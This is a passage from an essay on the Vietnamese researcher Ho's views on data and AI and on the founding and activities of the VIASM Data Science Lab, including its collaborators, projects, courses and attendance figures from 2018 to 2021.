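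Ho expected machine learning to extract the tacit knowledge in Vietnamese records, but a general model has often already acquired much of its knowledge from other sources. Local data are therefore less important for training a model and more important for giving it current facts. Users also need local data to check the model's answers. These uses are a good reason to keep building databases, though a somewhat different one from Ho's.

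### From data to AI to digital transformation

Ho's slides from 2015 to 2017 are mainly about data, with machine learning as one way of analysing them. The essay instead starts with AI, then moves to machine learning and finally to databases. That order suited readers interested in robots, but it makes databases look like a means to AI, when some of their benefits, as with the pig counts, would come without it.

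Ho was interested in national development before he wrote the essay. In the title of his *VNU Journal of Science* article, which VISTA lists, he called innovation in science and technology "the key for Vietnam's Development". The title does not mention data or AI.

After the essay, Ho turned to digital transformation, the reorganisation of government and business around digital technology. He wrote *Hỏi đáp về chuyển đổi số* ("Questions and answers on digital transformation", 2020) with Nguyễn Huy Dũng and Nguyễn Nhật Quang, and *Chuyển đổi số thế nào* ("How to carry out digital transformation", 2022) with Nguyễn Nhật Quang. Nguyễn Huy Dũng was a deputy information minister by 2023, so Ho had at least one connection to the ministry that drew up the 2024 action plan. It is unknown whether Ho had any part in the plan.

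## Data skills and the founding of the VIASM Data Science Lab

Databases are useful only if people can work with them, so Ho also called for training, mainly of experts. The lab he took charge of in 2018 began by teaching students and researchers.

### Three kinds of skill

Any citizen or official may need data literacy, the ability to read, question and use data. The term may not be Ho's own. Professionals such as doctors and farm planners also have to turn a practical problem into a question that data can answer. Specialists build the database, choose a method and test the result.

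Suppose a province learns that 40 patients in district A reacted badly to a drug, against 20 in district B. The province would probably investigate A unless a data-literate official asked how many patients took the drug. If 8,000 did in A and 2,000 in B, the rates are 0.5% and 1%, so B is the district to worry about. A doctor might then ask whether B's patients were older or taking other drugs, and a specialist would look for a way to compare similar patients using incomplete records.

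Ho's texts are mostly about specialists. *AI nào cho Việt Nam?* covers training in part of one sentence, which begins "of course": Vietnam needs to train an elite AI workforce and connect AI people at home with those abroad. His "Data Science Overview" deck outlines a master's programme and ends with a message about opportunities for Vietnamese mathematics and computing.

He made a similar appeal to more than 200 researchers and students at the University of Science and Technology of Hanoi (USTH) on 10 September 2018. According to USTH (2018), he called data science "the key to digital technology". He wanted Vietnam to build its data infrastructure while training a qualified workforce, especially "elite" experts.

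There is a good case for training an elite first, because a country short of teachers cannot train everyone at once. A few strong specialists can develop tools for the Vietnamese language and train the next group. They also depend on people who know the field and on the nurses and clerks who keep the records, since Ho estimates that most of the effort goes into defining the problem and preparing the data.

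USTH adds a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that makes the same point, though nothing indicates that Ho cited it. McKinsey expected that by 2018 the United States might lack 140,000 to 190,000 data analysts and 1.5 million managers who knew enough about big data to make better decisions with it, or eight to eleven managers for every analyst. The ratio in Vietnam could be quite different, but Vietnam too would need many more people who can use an analysis than who can produce one.

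Ho took some account of these people. His definition of data science includes knowledge of the field, and his essay teaches a little data literacy. But he does not explain in it how a shop owner or a provincial official would learn to use data.

### The opening in April 2018

The lab opened on the afternoon of 13 April 2018 in VIASM's conference room. The programme (VIASM, 2018) began with a 90-minute lecture by Hiroshi Motoda, "Artificial Intelligence Research in the era of Data Science". Motoda was a professor emeritus of Osaka University and a scientific adviser to the Asian Office of Aerospace Research and Development, the US Air Force body that had funded two of Ho's projects.

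In his abstract, Motoda described how mainstream AI research, which began in the 1950s, shifted to machine learning and data mining and grew into the discipline of data science. Ho took a different view in an essay later that year, writing that data science can count as part of AI in the broad sense. Motoda also wrote that researchers must consider both the positive and negative aspects of data science. He did not specify the negative ones in the abstract, and Ho wrote little about them in his essay.

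VIASM's *Annual Report 2018* (2019) names Ho as the lab's leader and lists eight core collaborators:

| Home institution | Core collaborators |
|---|---|
| Thuyloi University | Nguyễn Thanh Tùng, Đặng Thị Thu Hiền |
| VNU University of Science | Nguyễn Thị Minh Huyền, Lê Hồng Phương |
| VNU University of Engineering and Technology | Phan Xuân Hiếu |
| Hanoi University of Science and Technology (HUST) | Thân Quang Khoát |
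| Posts and Telecommunications Institute of Technology | Ngô Xuân Bách |
| Institute of Information Technology | Nguyễn Đức Dũng |

Thân Quang Khoát, or Khoat Than, had worked with Ho on compressing the Webspam documents, and Ho began his career at the Institute of Information Technology. VIASM lists all eight under their home institutions, so they probably worked for the lab part-time. Five of them taught a three-day course with Ho and Motoda, "Artificial intelligence in data science", which started on the day of the opening.

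### Why a mathematics institute?

No founding statement for the lab is known, so the reasons for putting it at VIASM can only be inferred. Hanoi already had at least one data science lab. SOICT's *Lab Khoa học dữ liệu* ("Data Science Lab") gives 2016 as the founding year of a five-person group at HUST's computing school, on the campus where VIASM then had its offices.

One reason was probably the National Programme for the Development of Mathematics, which ran from 2010 to 2020. The government created VIASM in 2010 as part of this programme, and the institute came to coordinate many of its activities. In its report for 2018, VIASM lists the lab first among the specific programme objectives it had met that year, followed by two applied mathematics projects, one of which was to model how salt water spreads into the Mekong Delta. VIASM wrote this after the lab had opened, so it does not prove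 that anyone planned a data science lab in 2010. The lab may have counted towards a broader aim of developing applied mathematics.

The subject also suited the institute. Ho regarded the mathematical models of statistics as a foundation of machine learning, and VIASM could find people to teach that foundation. In May 2018, for example, Vũ Hà Văn of Yale taught a course there on matrix computation in data science. The fit was only partial, though, because much data work is not mathematics. SOICT's lab also studies how to collect and store large-scale data, which a computing school is better equipped to do.

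VIASM could also bring together specialists from several universities without hiring them away. It had 12 office staff and desks for 34 researchers, and most of the 89 researchers it selected in 2018 stayed for two to six months before returning to their own institutions. Its usual research groups broke up after a few months, but a lab with a director and named members could keep people working together for longer.

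Ho himself may have been as important as any of this. He was leaving his post in Japan and already had a senior role at VIASM, so the institute had a candidate to direct the lab. In May 2018 the education ministry also named him to the executive board of the national mathematics programme.

### What the lab produced

By the end of 2019 the lab was advising government, helping universities design courses and working on practical projects. VIASM's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) lists three projects with outside data:

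- a system called ViSTM for mining administrative and legal documents in Ho Chi Minh City
- an analysis of aviation data at Vietnam Airlines
- an analysis of traffic data at the Ministry of Transport

ViSTM closely resembles the first example in Ho's essay, on government documents, so the lab had started on one of his priorities within about a year of the essay. VIASM does not report how well the system worked or whether officials used it.

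The lab also advised on a national digital transformation plan led by the information ministry. This work links Ho to the ministry more directly than his later book with one of its officials. Ho became deputy chair of an advisory council on information technology in health care. Members of the lab spoke about AI and digital transformation in six cities and provinces.

In 2020 the lab held monthly seminars on machine learning, including transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A text-mining group met weekly. According to VIASM's *Annual Report 2020*, the lab developed methods for analysing commercial vehicles' tracking data in real time and tried machine learning on weather and water data. It also helped write Ho's question-and-answer book on digital transformation. The lab still had its own section in VIASM's *Annual Report 2021*.

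These entries show that the lab was busy and that ministries and companies wanted its help. The entries list no error rates, savings or decisions changed by an analysis, so they cannot show how useful the work was.

The lab's fourth project in 2019 was to help evaluate the national mathematics programme. VIASM later reported that the programme had met five of its six specific goals, and that Vietnam had risen from about 50th–55th in the world to 35th–40th by number of international mathematics publications. The publication count is fairly easy to check, but the verdict on the goals was not independent, because VIASM coordinated the programme and the lab's director sat on its board.

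### Links with researchers abroad

Ho wanted to connect specialists in Vietnam and abroad, and teaching partly fulfilled this wish. His fellow lecturers at the "Data Science week" in August 2018 were Lê Hồng Vân from the Czech Republic, Nguyễn Xuân Long from the United States and Nguyễn Hùng Sơn from Poland.

Short visits are easier to arrange than permanent returns but more vulnerable to disruption. VIASM received eight international guests in early 2020, before the pandemic kept away foreign scientists and Vietnamese researchers working abroad.

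Bùi Hải Hưng, who had taught on the 2017 course while a researcher at Adobe, made a longer-term move. By 2019, VIASM listed him as director of VinAI Research, part of the Vietnamese conglomerate Vingroup. There is no evidence that the lab influenced his move, but the move suggests that a large company could attract the kind of expert Ho had once hoped universities would recruit.

### Attendance and learning

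VIASM counted more than 450 attendances at its 2018 courses on data science, AI and machine learning. The figures for the five courses add up to 454:

| Course | Dates in 2018 | Attendances |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence in data science | 13–15 April | 107 |
| Matrix computation in data science | 6–11 May | 59 |
| Data Science week | 21–30 August | 202 |
| Deep learning | 9 September – 31 October | 50 |
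| Essential mathematics and computing for data science | December weekends | 36 |

The five data science courses in 2018 had 454 attendances in total. Some people may have attended more than one course, so the number of different people was between 202, the size of the largest course, and 454. The five courses made up about three quarters of attendances at all VIASM's courses and specialised schools that year, so data science was clearly in demand. It is harder to tell whether demand was growing, because the single short course in May 2017 drew 662 people, only 262 of them in Hanoi, while all the 2018 courses took place in Hanoi or nearby Quảng Ninh province.

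VIASM's annual report gives 62 participants for a course on statistical learning in April 2019, while VIASM's *Course* (2019), an account of the event, gives about 50. According to *Course*, they came from universities, research institutes and businesses, in fields that included banking, health care and aviation. So VIASM was reaching some professionals who might use data methods in their own work, as well as future specialists.

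In late 2019 VIASM selected 50 people for a course on data mining in finance, insurance and retail, and 35 for a 20-session course on the foundations of data science. Its annual reports give attendance figures but no test results, so they do not show whether anyone's skills improved. Selection may improve the teaching, but it makes the effect of a course harder to measure. For example, if the people admitted later scored 80 on a test and those turned away scored 60, but the first group would have scored 75 anyway, the course added 5 points, not 20. VIASM could have measured the effect by choosing at random among qualified applicants and testing both groups afterwards.

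Training teachers may matter more than any of these courses. In 2019 VIASM taught modern statistics, and how to teach it, to 98 lecturers from nearly 50 universities. If each teaches 100 students a year, better teaching could reach 9,800 students annually. The lab's advice on university curricula could also reach many students. In 2020 the lab helped develop an AI and data science curriculum for trial at three institutions, including HUST's computing school.

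VIASM describes its 2018 short courses as meant for students and young scientists, and Ho's September talk also had an academic audience. He spoke to a more general audience on 4 November 2018 at VIASM's Math Open Day, a festival for pupils and parents at a Hanoi secondary school. His lecture there had the same title as his essay. Nearly 2,000 people came to the festival, but the report does not give the attendance at his lecture. At the Ho Chi Minh City festival that December, he joined a panel called "What is the point of learning maths?"

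Such events can interest people in data, but one lecture is unlikely to teach them to question a statistic, and schools have much more time to do so. Vietnam's new school curriculum makes statistics and probability one of the three main strands of mathematics, and VIASM held a lecture on it for teachers and trainee teachers in November 2019. The curriculum is more likely than the lab's courses to spread general data literacy, though Ho's essay does not mention schools.
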